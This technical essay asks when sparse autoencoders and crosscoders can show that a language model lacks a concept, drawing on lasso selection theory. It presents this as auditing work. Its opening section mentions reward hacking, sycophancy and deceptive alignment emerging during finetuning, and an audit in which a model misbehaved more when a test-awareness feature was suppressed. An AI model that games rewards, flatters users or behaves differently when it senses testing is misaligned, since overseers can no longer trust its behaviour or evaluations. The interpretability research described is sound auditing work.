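# When sparse dictionary methods can be trusted to say a feature is absent from a model

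## What it means to say a feature is absent

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. One of the main tools researchers use to work out what the numbers represent is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks them down into a dictionary of candidate concepts. A crosscoder builds one such dictionary for two models at once, so that researchers can compare them. People use these dictionaries to list what a model represents. They sometimes also argue that a model lacks a concept, either because the dictionary has no entry for it or because a crosscoder's entry for it is blank for that model.

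The best-known argument of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with one million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model, and of the base model from which Anthropic had finetuned it. (A base model has only learned to continue text; further training turns it into an assistant.) Each entry has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model, and the entries fell into three groups when the researchers compared the lengths of these directions. About 99 percent had directions of substantial length in both models. Between four and five thousand had a direction in the chat model but one of length close to zero in the base model, and a similar number had the reverse. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that the one-sided entries marked concepts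 "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". They described the work as preliminary and reported that they could not immediately interpret most of these entries. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reproduced the core result on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a dictionary of 16,384 entries.

Researchers want to establish that a feature is absent mostly for safety auditing. A programmer reviewing an update reads only the changes, not the whole program, and "model diffing" is an attempt to do the same for neural networks. Finetuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its changes should be fewer and easier to understand. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) lists reward hacking, sycophancy and deceptive alignment among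 the behaviours that emerge during finetuning. Ordinary tests only catch behaviours that somebody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that a diff could have flagged the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a pre-release audit that compared the model's internal features at different points in training. A feature the auditors labelled "Fake or suspicious content" had become more active on test prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. When the auditors suppressed this feature, the model misbehaved more often.

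In an audit like that, a false absence (a report that a model lacks a concept it actually has) can do harm in two ways. If the report is about the base model, the developers will look for the concept's origin in the finetuning data, where it isn't. If the report is about the finetuned model, they may conclude that safety training removed a concept that is still there.

### Activations, dictionaries and penalties

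An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given token. In Gemma 2 2B, it has 2,304 entries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) sets out two assumptions about these vectors that dictionary methods rely on. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction (more generally, a low-dimensional subspace), so an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The second, called superposition, is that a network can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided each concept is active on only a few inputs.

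A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model uses superposition to represent more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and an activation that contains one concept will also appear to contain a little of any concept whose direction overlaps with that one's.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. Its entries are called latents, and each latent $j$ has an activation strength $f_j(x) \ge 0$, which an encoder computes from the activation $x$, and a decoder direction $d_j$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

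$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\right],$$

and in their experiments they rescale every $d_j$ to length one after each training step. The second term is the L1 penalty. Every unit of latent activation costs $\lambda$, and the first unit costs as much as the tenth.

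Suppose a single latent has a sparsity penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and the activation contains 3 units of its concept. The loss is lowest at $f = 2$, because going from 2 to 3 reduces the reconstruction term by only 0.5 but raises the penalty by 1. This downward bias on latents that stay active is called shrinkage. If the activation contains only 0.8 units, the loss is lowest at exactly $f = 0$, so the latent is off even though the concept is present.

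TopK training has no L1 penalty on the size of activations. The network computes all the latent activations, keeps the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a complicated token can have more than $k$ active latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the result for one input does not depend on the rest of the batch, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Both rules let the researcher choose L0, the average number of latents active on a token, directly, whereas an L1 penalty sets it indirectly through $\lambda$. A weakly present concept can end up at zero under L1 because its latent did not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty,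 or under TopK because other latents had larger activations.

A crosscoder takes in the activations of two models on the same token and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent, which both models share. The decoder directions are separate:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

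Both models share the activation $f_j$, so a latent that is active for one is active for the other. It can contribute to just one model's reconstruction only if its direction in the other model is very short. The L1 version penalizes the length in each model separately, through the term $\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$. The BatchTopK version ranks latents by $f_j$ times the same sum of lengths, but does not penalize length.

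This is the basis for Lindsey and colleagues' proposal. If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction for it doesn't improve the base reconstruction but still adds to the training penalty, so training should shrink it to zero. That reasoning is sound, but the proposal depends on the converse, that a base direction of zero length means the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues built their paper around doubting this converse.

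### How short is "absent"?

In practice nobody requires a length of exactly zero. Researchers compute a relative decoder norm, a score that compares the lengths of a latent's two directions, and call the latent shared or exclusive according to where it falls. Minder and colleagues use what they call the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

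Under one scheme, a latent is chat-only if it scores from 0.9 to 1, shared if it scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1. Latents with scores between these ranges get no label.

When the chat direction is longer than the base direction, the formula simplifies to $1 - r/2$, where $r$ is the length of the base direction divided by that of the chat direction. A score of 0.9 then means $r = 0.2$, so a latent can count as chat-only even though its base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction. Even if the method makes no errors, "absent from the base model" therefore means "weak in the base model".

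There is a second convention, and it is easy to mix up with the first because both run from 0 to 1 with 0.5 in the middle. Jiralerspong and Bricken, like *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), take one model's share of the summed lengths, which for the chat model is $\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| / (\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)$. The same latent gets different scores:

| Base length ÷ chat length | Relative norm difference | Chat share of summed lengths |
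|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/19 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4/5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cut-offs also differ. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent exclusive when its relative decoder norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. If that norm is one direction's share of the summed lengths, one direction must be less than a nineteenth as long as the other, which is much stricter than a cut-off of one fifth.

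Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and treated the 500 latents with the most extreme scores on each side as exclusive. The latents on the Llama side had an average share of 0.888. A latent at that average has a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as its Llama direction, so it would pass Minder and colleagues' cut-off but fail the 0.95 one. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that in a standard crosscoder (theirs used BatchTopK), a direction almost never has a length of exactly zero.

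The scores also depend on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side, including the scores of shared latents.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher reports that a base model lacks the concept of refusing a request. The report might rest on any of four findings:

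1. No latent in the dictionary matches the concept.
2. A latent matches it, but has a near-zero direction in the base model.
3. The concept cannot be read from the base model's activations.
4. The base model does not use the concept.

The first two are facts about a dictionary that somebody trained. The last two are facts about the model.

A missing latent is weak evidence on its own that a feature is absent, because dictionaries are far from complete. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even Anthropic's largest SAEs are "nowhere close to exhausting the representational capacity" of the models they describe. Jiralerspong and Bricken derived directions in Llama for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour without using a dictionary, then compared each with all 131,072 latents of their crosscoder. The best matches scored 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and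 0 means perpendicular. Adding the sycophantic direction to Llama's activations still made its answers sycophantic, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a close match that Llama had no such concept.

A near-zero direction can be an artifact of training, even though the dictionary contains the concept and training could have used it for both models. Minder and colleagues showed that L1 training can zero the base direction of a concept that the base model has (Complete Shrinkage) or split a shared concept into separate latents for each model (Latent Decoupling). On Gemma 2 2B, these errors account for most of the latents that the L1 crosscoder marks as chat-only. An auditor would also want to know whether chat training created a concept or caused an existing one to fire on different inputs, but a crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases because the two models share each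 latent's activation. Minder and colleagues say their work does not solve this problem.

One can test whether a concept is readable from a model's activations without a dictionary, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the concept is present. If the probe fails, a more flexible one might still find the concept. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. Anthropic ran into this second problem in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. Features related to being tested could modestly distinguish transcripts in which the model remarked that it was being tested from those in which it did not. But the transcripts included those remarks, so the features might only have been responding to remarks the model had already made.

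To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to suppress or add the direction and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with the "Fake or suspicious content" feature. However, if no method could recover a concept from a layer's activations on any token, then the later layers could not be using it, since those activations are all the input they get. A zero in the dictionary does not by itself show that a concept is absent from the model. That inference requires knowing when the training procedure produces zeros in the right places.

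### The lasso

Statisticians have studied that question for decades in a simpler setting, the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Given an outcome $y$ and a matrix $X$ whose columns are the variables, the lasso picks the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise $\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would only make them smaller, but the L1 penalty sets some of them exactly to zero (*High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, 2026). Chaudhry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed dictionary, the ideal latent activations of an L1-trained SAE solve the same problem, with the model's activation as the outcome, the decoder directions as the variables, and the latent activations as the coefficients. Each token is a separate regression. For Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, each regression has 2,304 data points and about seven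 times as many variables. Asking whether a concept is really absent from a token then amounts to asking whether a coefficient that the lasso set to zero is truly zero. The correspondence is not exact, because an SAE's encoder only approximates the lasso solution in a single pass, and the variables are themselves learned from data. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010), a signal-processing paper, warned that a dictionary and a regression's matrix of variables play very different roles. A crosscoder's missing base direction needs one more adjustment, because that zero is in the dictionary and not in the latent activations. To treat it as a lasso zero, one has to swap the roles, so that the latent activations over many tokens are the variables, the entries of the base direction are the coefficients, and the penalty applies to the length of that direction as a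 whole.

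## When the lasso sets the right coefficients to zero

It takes only a little algebra to see where the lasso's zeros come from. Suppose the outcome is $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the true coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and write $\hat\beta$ for the lasso's estimate. Scale every variable (each column $x_j$ of $X$) to length one, and put a half in front of the squared error, as in the SAE loss. The estimate then minimises

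$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j| .$$

The factor of $1/2$ only rescales $\lambda$. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) omits it, so its formulas have $\lambda/2$ where the ones below have $\lambda$.

Now imagine raising one coefficient by a tiny amount $\delta$. The squared-error term falls by $\delta$ times $x_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta)$, which is the overlap between the variable and the residual (the part of the outcome that the estimate leaves unexplained). The penalty rises by $\delta\lambda$, unless the coefficient was negative. At the minimum, no small change in either direction can pay for itself, so

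$$x_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j) \quad \text{if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad \left|x_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta)\right| \le \lambda \quad \text{if } \hat\beta_j = 0 .$$

In other words, every variable the lasso keeps has an overlap of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, and every variable it drops has an overlap of at most $\lambda$. The problem is convex, so any $\hat\beta$ that meets these conditions is a solution.

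### Uncorrelated variables

Take first the case where the variables are all at right angles to one another, so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix. As Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, explain, the problem then splits into a separate one for each variable. Let $z_j = x_j^\top y$, which is the estimate that ordinary regression without a penalty would give. The overlap of $x_j$ with the residual is now just $z_j - \hat\beta_j$, and the optimality conditions become

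$$\hat\beta_j = \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j| - \lambda,\; 0) .$$

This rule is soft thresholding. An estimate of size $z$ becomes $z - \lambda$, or zero if $z$ is smaller than $\lambda$.

So even in the most favorable setting, a zero only means that $z_j$ was no larger in magnitude than the penalty $\lambda$. Because $z_j$ is the true coefficient plus some noise, this cut-off is inexact for the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is exactly $\lambda$, the lasso estimates it as zero about half the time.

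Fan and Lv's review also gives a way to compare penalties by their slopes. A penalty must have a positive slope at the origin to produce exact zeros, and its slope must fall to zero for large coefficients to leave them nearly unbiased. The L1 penalty has slope $\lambda$ everywhere, so it produces zeros but shrinks a coefficient of 100 by as much as a coefficient of 2.

TopK has no such slope, so with perpendicular variables it doesn't shrink the estimates it keeps. Its cut-off is the size of the smallest estimate kept, which changes from token to token. TopK could therefore keep a concept with $z = 3$ on a token where few other concepts are active and drop it on a token where many are. L1 with perpendicular variables would treat the concept the same way on both tokens.

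### Two kinds of mistake

Statisticians call a method selection consistent if the probability that it picks exactly the support (the variables whose true coefficients are not zero) approaches one as the data grow. Sign consistency also requires every coefficient it keeps to have the right sign. Zhao and Yu use sign consistency partly because their proofs need it and partly because a model with reversed signs hardly counts as correct. Neither property guarantees that the estimated coefficients are close to their true values, or follows from it.

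A selected set can differ from the support by including an irrelevant variable (a false inclusion) or by leaving out a relevant one (a false exclusion). A false exclusion is the lasso's version of a false absence, so anyone claiming that a concept is absent needs protection from false exclusions. Protection from false inclusions doesn't directly help, because a method that sets every coefficient to zero avoids all false inclusions while dropping every relevant variable.

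*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) reports a simulation in which the lasso missed more than a third of the true links in a network but reported only two false ones. The network had 1,000 variables and 1,747 true links between pairs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann drew 600 observations and used the lasso to regress each variable on all the others, with the penalty set to keep false links rare. The lasso found 1,109 of the true links and missed 638.

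Almost all of the lasso's zeros were still correct. The 1,000 variables form nearly half a million pairs, and hardly any of those were linked, so fewer than one zero in 700 was a mistake. But the lasso missed more than a third of the links that did exist. That miss rate is more relevant than the error rate among zeros to an auditor who already has some reason to suspect that a model has a particular concept.

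### The two conditions

Suppose the lasso has found the right support, $S$, with all the right signs, and that there is no noise. What would have to be true? Write $X_S$ for the relevant variables. Each of them must have an overlap of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, and solving those equations gives

$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S - \lambda\,(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S) .$$

The term after the minus sign is the shrinkage. It must not push any coefficient to zero or past it, so it is enough that for every relevant variable

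$$|\beta_j| > \lambda \left|\left[(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right]_j\right| .$$

This is the minimum-signal condition. When the variables are perpendicular, the right-hand side is $\lambda$, but correlations among the relevant variables can make it much larger.

The irrelevant variables have to stay at zero. With the estimate above, the residual is $\lambda X_S (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)$. An irrelevant variable $x_j$ stays out only if its overlap with this residual is at most $\lambda$. Both sides contain $\lambda$, so it cancels, and what is left (with a strict inequality) is the irrepresentable condition:

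$$\left| x_j^\top X_S (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S) \right| < 1 \quad \text{for every irrelevant } x_j .$$

The condition applies to the coefficients from regressing the irrelevant variable on the relevant ones. After flipping the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative true effect, their sum must lie between −1 and 1. If it doesn't, the correct answer leaves too large an overlap between an irrelevant variable and the residual, so the lasso includes an irrelevant variable. Changing the penalty $\lambda$ can't fix this, although lowering it makes the minimum-signal condition easier to meet.

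Several people reached the irrepresentable condition at about the same time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann called it neighbourhood stability, and Zhao and Yu gave it its present name. Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006) states both noise-free conditions in the form above, apart from scaling. With noise, the total has to stay below 1 by some margin. In Zhao and Yu's bound on the probability of success, a larger $\lambda$ makes it less likely that noise brings in an irrelevant variable, but also less likely that every true coefficient stays nonzero.

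Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Constraints and Conditions*, explain that the irrepresentable condition prevents false positives, but controlling false negatives also requires a minimum-signal condition. In *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, Wainwright (2009) separates these two guarantees in his main theorem for a fixed set of variables. He assumes a stronger version of the irrepresentable condition that covers every possible pattern of signs. Under this condition and with a large enough penalty, the selected set very probably lies inside the support, though it may be smaller. The theorem guarantees that nothing is missing only when he adds a lower bound on the true coefficients.

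He also proves a converse. If a true coefficient is no larger than the shrinkage in its position and has the same sign, the lasso recovers the signed support at most half the time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show, under some extra assumptions, that even as the sample grows, the lasso misses a link with probability approaching one if the link weakens faster than the penalty does.

The irrepresentable condition can fail even when every correlation is modest, because the correlations can add up. Gauraha and Parui give an example with four uncorrelated relevant variables and one irrelevant variable that has correlation $\rho$ with each. When all four true coefficients are positive, the correlations sum to $4\rho$, and the condition fails once $\rho$ reaches a quarter. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds if every pairwise correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant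 variables. With 50 relevant variables, that bound is about 0.01.

They also drew correlation matrices at random and counted how many met the condition. With 8 variables, one of them relevant, all the matrices did. With 256 variables, 19.5 percent did when 32 variables were relevant, and none did when 64 were. In another simulation, with 32 variables and 5 relevant, they ran the lasso a thousand times on each of 100 random designs. Some penalty nearly always gave the right answer when the total was below about 0.8, but hardly any run had a penalty that worked when the total was above about 1.3.

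### A blend that displaces its parts

Zhao and Yu's smallest example has three variables. The first two are independent with variance one, and the third is mostly a blend of them:

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e ,$$

where $e$ is independent noise. The outcome depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$. If their true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total for $x_3$ is $2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3$, which is more than 1, and the condition fails. If they are −2 and 3, the total is $-2/3 + 2/3 = 0$, and it holds. The variables are the same in both cases, so one can't tell whether the condition holds from their correlations alone. (Latent activations in an SAE are never negative, so the first case is the one that resembles them.)

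When Zhao and Yu simulated the first case with 1,000 observations, $x_3$ was the first variable to enter as they relaxed the penalty, and it stayed in the model as they relaxed it further. The large-sample solution follows from the optimality conditions. In the table, the squared error is an average over observations, so the penalty and the coefficients are on the same scale.

| Penalty | Estimate for $x_1$ (true value 2) | Estimate for $x_2$ (true value 3) | Estimate for $x_3$ (true value 0) |
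|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The theory predicts the false inclusion of $x_3$, but the zeros for $x_1$ are more worrying for claims of absence. At a penalty of 1, the true coefficient of $x_1$, which is 2, easily meets the minimum-signal condition, since the shrinkage at the correct answer would be only 1. The lasso still drops $x_1$ because $x_3$ already accounts for much of what $x_1$ would explain. The estimated coefficient of $x_1$ stays at zero until the penalty falls below two thirds, a third of the true coefficient. The irrepresentable condition therefore matters indirectly for absence claims, because wrongly including an irrelevant variable can cause the lasso to drop a relevant one.

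TopK would not necessarily do better. The overlaps of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ with the outcome are 2, 3 and 3.33, so a TopK rule with $k = 2$ that ranked variables by overlap would keep $x_3$ and $x_2$ and drop $x_1$. A search over every pair of variables would find the correct pair, because no other pair fits as well. Zhao and Yu point out that such exhaustive methods stay consistent where the lasso fails, but require too much computation for even a moderate number of variables.

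### Two relevant variables that partly cancel

The lasso can also make a false exclusion with no irrelevant variable in sight. Take two variables of length one with correlation $r$, both with positive true coefficients, and no noise:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 .$$

The irrepresentable condition holds trivially here, because there is nothing to include by mistake. When does the lasso drop $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$?

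If $\hat\beta_2 = 0$ and $\hat\beta_1 > 0$, the overlap of $x_1$ with the residual must be $\lambda$. That overlap is $\beta_1 + r\beta_2 - \hat\beta_1$, so

$$\hat\beta_1 = \beta_1 + r\beta_2 - \lambda .$$

The overlap of $x_2$ with the residual is $r\beta_1 + \beta_2 - r\hat\beta_1$. Substituting for $\hat\beta_1$ turns this into $(1 - r^2)\beta_2 + r\lambda$, which must be at most $\lambda$. (It can't fall below $-\lambda$ when $\beta_2$ is positive.) Subtract $r\lambda$ from both sides and divide by $1 - r^2 = (1-r)(1+r)$, and the condition for a zero is

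$$\beta_2 \le \frac{\lambda}{1 + r} .$$

When the variables are uncorrelated, the cut-off equals the penalty $\lambda$. It rises to $2\lambda$ at $r = -0.5$, $5\lambda$ at $r = -0.8$, and $20\lambda$ at $r = -0.95$. A positive correlation lowers it, but never below $\lambda/2$. These cut-offs assume that $x_1$ stays selected, which requires $\beta_1 + r\beta_2 > \lambda$.

For example, let $\lambda = 1$, $r = -0.8$, $\beta_1 = 10$ and $\beta_2 = 4$. The lasso estimates 5.8 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$, even though the true coefficient of $x_2$ is four times $\lambda$ and there is no noise. The two variables point in nearly opposite directions, so 4 units of each add up to a vector of length only about 2.5. Leaving those units out adds 3.2 to the squared-error term but reduces the penalty by 8.

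If the coefficients have opposite signs, a positive correlation raises the cut-off and a negative one lowers it. Latent activations can't be negative, so their cut-off rises only when the decoder directions point partly against each other.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

At $r = 1$ the two variables are identical, and the formula no longer applies because its derivation divides by $1 - r^2$. The outcome is $(\beta_1 + \beta_2)x_1$, and the lasso's objective depends only on the sum of the two estimates, as long as neither is negative. Any two nonnegative estimates that add up to $\beta_1 + \beta_2 - \lambda$ therefore minimize the objective, including a pair with zero for $x_2$ and a pair with zero for $x_1$. Which solution a researcher gets depends on the software, so a zero for $x_2$ is no evidence about $\beta_2$.

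A lemma in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper helps identify zeros like this. If a variable's overlap with the residual is strictly below $\lambda$ in one solution, its coefficient is zero in every solution. The dropped duplicate fails this check because its overlap is exactly $\lambda$. Passing the check only shows that the zero doesn't depend on which solution the software returns. In the example with coefficients 10 and 4, $x_2$ passes with an overlap of 0.64, below the threshold of 1, but its zero is still false.

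The lasso solution is unique for near-duplicates, but noise largely determines it. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the derivation above shifts the cut-off for $\beta_2$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is about seven times $\sigma$ at $r = 0.99$. Unless $\beta_2$ is much larger than that, the lasso is roughly as likely to set the coefficient of $x_2$ to zero as not. Noise also affects TopK, because it can determine which of two almost identical variables has the larger estimate.

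### What survives when the condition fails

Failing the irrepresentable condition doesn't make the lasso useless. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, replaced it with a weaker requirement, that no small set of variables comes too close to being linearly dependent. When this holds comfortably, and with a suitable penalty, the squared distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta$ is very probably at most a constant times

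$$\frac{\sigma^2 q \log p}{n} ,$$

where $q$ is the number of relevant variables, $p$ the total number and $n$ the number of observations. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate one could achieve by knowing the right variables in advance. The number of variables selected is at most a fixed multiple of $q$. So the typical result is a set that contains the important variables and some extras with small coefficients. The bottom row of the table above looks like this, with 1.7 and 2.7 for the true variables and 0.3 for the blend.

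If the distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta$ is at most $d$, then any variable with an estimate of zero has a true coefficient no larger than $d$ in magnitude. The zero estimate therefore limits how large the true coefficient can be, but doesn't show that it is zero. Asking whether a coefficient is small may also be more realistic than asking whether it is exactly zero. *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* drops the assumption that irrelevant coefficients are exactly zero and allows them to be small.

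Meinshausen and Yu show that discarding the lasso's small estimates in a second step can recover the exact support, provided the true coefficients are large enough. This two-step method places a weaker requirement on the variables than the lasso alone does, but even that requirement fails when variables are linearly dependent, as duplicates are.

Zhao and Yu say the lasso selects irrelevant variables because it shrinks the relevant coefficients. This leaves some of the relevant variables' effect in the residual, and the lasso fits it by giving nonzero coefficients to correlated irrelevant variables. Zhao and Yu suggest penalising large coefficients less, as the adaptive lasso does. The debiased lasso instead corrects the estimates afterwards.

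### Why tuning for prediction doesn't give the right zeros

A common way to choose $\lambda$ is cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this is the wrong criterion for selecting variables. Their example has a growing number of variables, all uncorrelated except for one correlated pair. With the penalty that is best for prediction, the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches one. This happens because the penalty is too small to keep irrelevant variables out, not because of correlation.

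A single $\lambda$ controls both how much the lasso shrinks coefficients and which ones it sets to zero, and the value that predicts best can be too low to exclude every irrelevant variable. Consider soft thresholding with 1,000 irrelevant variables and one relevant variable with a coefficient of 10, all perpendicular, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each $z_j$. Shrinkage adds about $\lambda^2$ to the squared error of the large coefficient, which strongly favors a low $\lambda$. An irrelevant variable that the lasso selects usually has a tiny coefficient and does little damage to prediction. The total error is lowest at a $\lambda$ of about 2.64, where the lasso selects about eight irrelevant variables. A 95 percent chance of excluding them all requires a $\lambda$ of about 4.06.

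When a relevant variable has a coefficient of 3, the lasso sets it to zero 86 percent of the time at the penalty of 4.06 and 36 percent of the time at 2.64. Tuning for prediction therefore causes fewer false exclusions than tuning to keep irrelevant variables out, but it still excludes many weak signals. A penalty that a researcher sets to reach a chosen L0 comes from neither calculation and could be above or below either value. Lowering the penalty to 1 would reduce the chance of missing the coefficient of 3 to about 2 percent, but the lasso would then also select about 317 of the 1,000 irrelevant variables.

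## Whether lasso guarantees carry over to learned dictionaries

The lasso results assume that the statistician already has the right variables. A dictionary method has to learn them, and its one-pass encoder only approximates the lasso solution. There are also far more directions than dimensions, and the researcher chooses how many latents are active.

Chaudhry and colleagues point out that in classical sparse recovery, the number of nonzero coefficients is an unknown but fixed property of the data, whereas interpretability researchers choose it to balance readability against reconstruction. The lasso guarantees concern the number in the data. If a token contains 100 concepts, training a crosscoder with an L0 of 30 leaves about 70 of them without an active latent and makes the recovery problem no easier.

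### When the variables are learned

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, assumes the matrix of directions is known. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the directions also have to be learned.

A learned dictionary can mislead even if the encoder is perfect. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy when every token gets its best possible latent activations. One condition is that no latent fires only when another does, unless their directions are identical.

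The sparsity penalty can produce a dictionary that misses a feature that is present. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions, and a token about a labrador contains one unit of each. With one latent per concept, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the token equally well with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which the "dog" latent is off for labradors. TopK training has a similar incentive, because the combined latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. The zero for "dog" is a false absence, even though it may be the correct lasso solution for the learned variables. Dorrell found no pairs that break the optimality condition among about 3,700 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

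Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out some concepts. If a concept's strength varies widely while each latent is off, making a small change to the dictionary to capture part of the concept doesn't reduce the loss. The dictionary can leave out more such concepts when $\lambda$ is larger.

### How similar the directions are

Even if training has found the right directions, the lasso must still put its zeros in the right places. One way to guarantee this uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, which is the largest overlap (in absolute value) between any two directions of length one. It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are duplicates.

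Take $k$ active latents and one inactive latent. The inactive direction's overlaps with the active ones add up to at most $k\mu$, and the overlaps among the active directions can magnify this by a factor of at most $1/(1-(k-1)\mu)$. The total in the irrepresentable condition is therefore at most

$$\frac{k\mu}{1-(k-1)\mu},$$

which is less than 1 whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

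This is Zhao and Yu's bound on pairwise correlations, rearranged to give the number of active latents. When it holds, no combination of $k$ active latents can break the irrepresentable condition. (Weak concepts can still fall below the penalty.)

Coherence can't be arbitrarily small when $N$ directions share $m$ dimensions and $N > m$. Put all the pairwise overlaps into an $N \times N$ matrix. It has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they sum to $N$, so their squares sum to at least $N^2/m$. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum. The diagonal accounts for only $N$ of it, and the other $N(N-1)$ entries must make up the rest. The largest overlap is at least as large as their root mean square, which gives the Welch bound:

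$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}} .$$

For a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, stacking the two models' activations gives $2 \times 2{,}304 = 4{,}608$ dimensions. By the Welch bound, the coherence $\mu$ is then at least about 0.0143, so the guarantee covers at most 35 active latents, even if the dictionary reaches that minimum. In practice, roughly 100 latents are active on a token. Covering 100 would require a coherence below $1/199$, which the Welch bound rules out for any dictionary with more than about 5,200 latents in that space.

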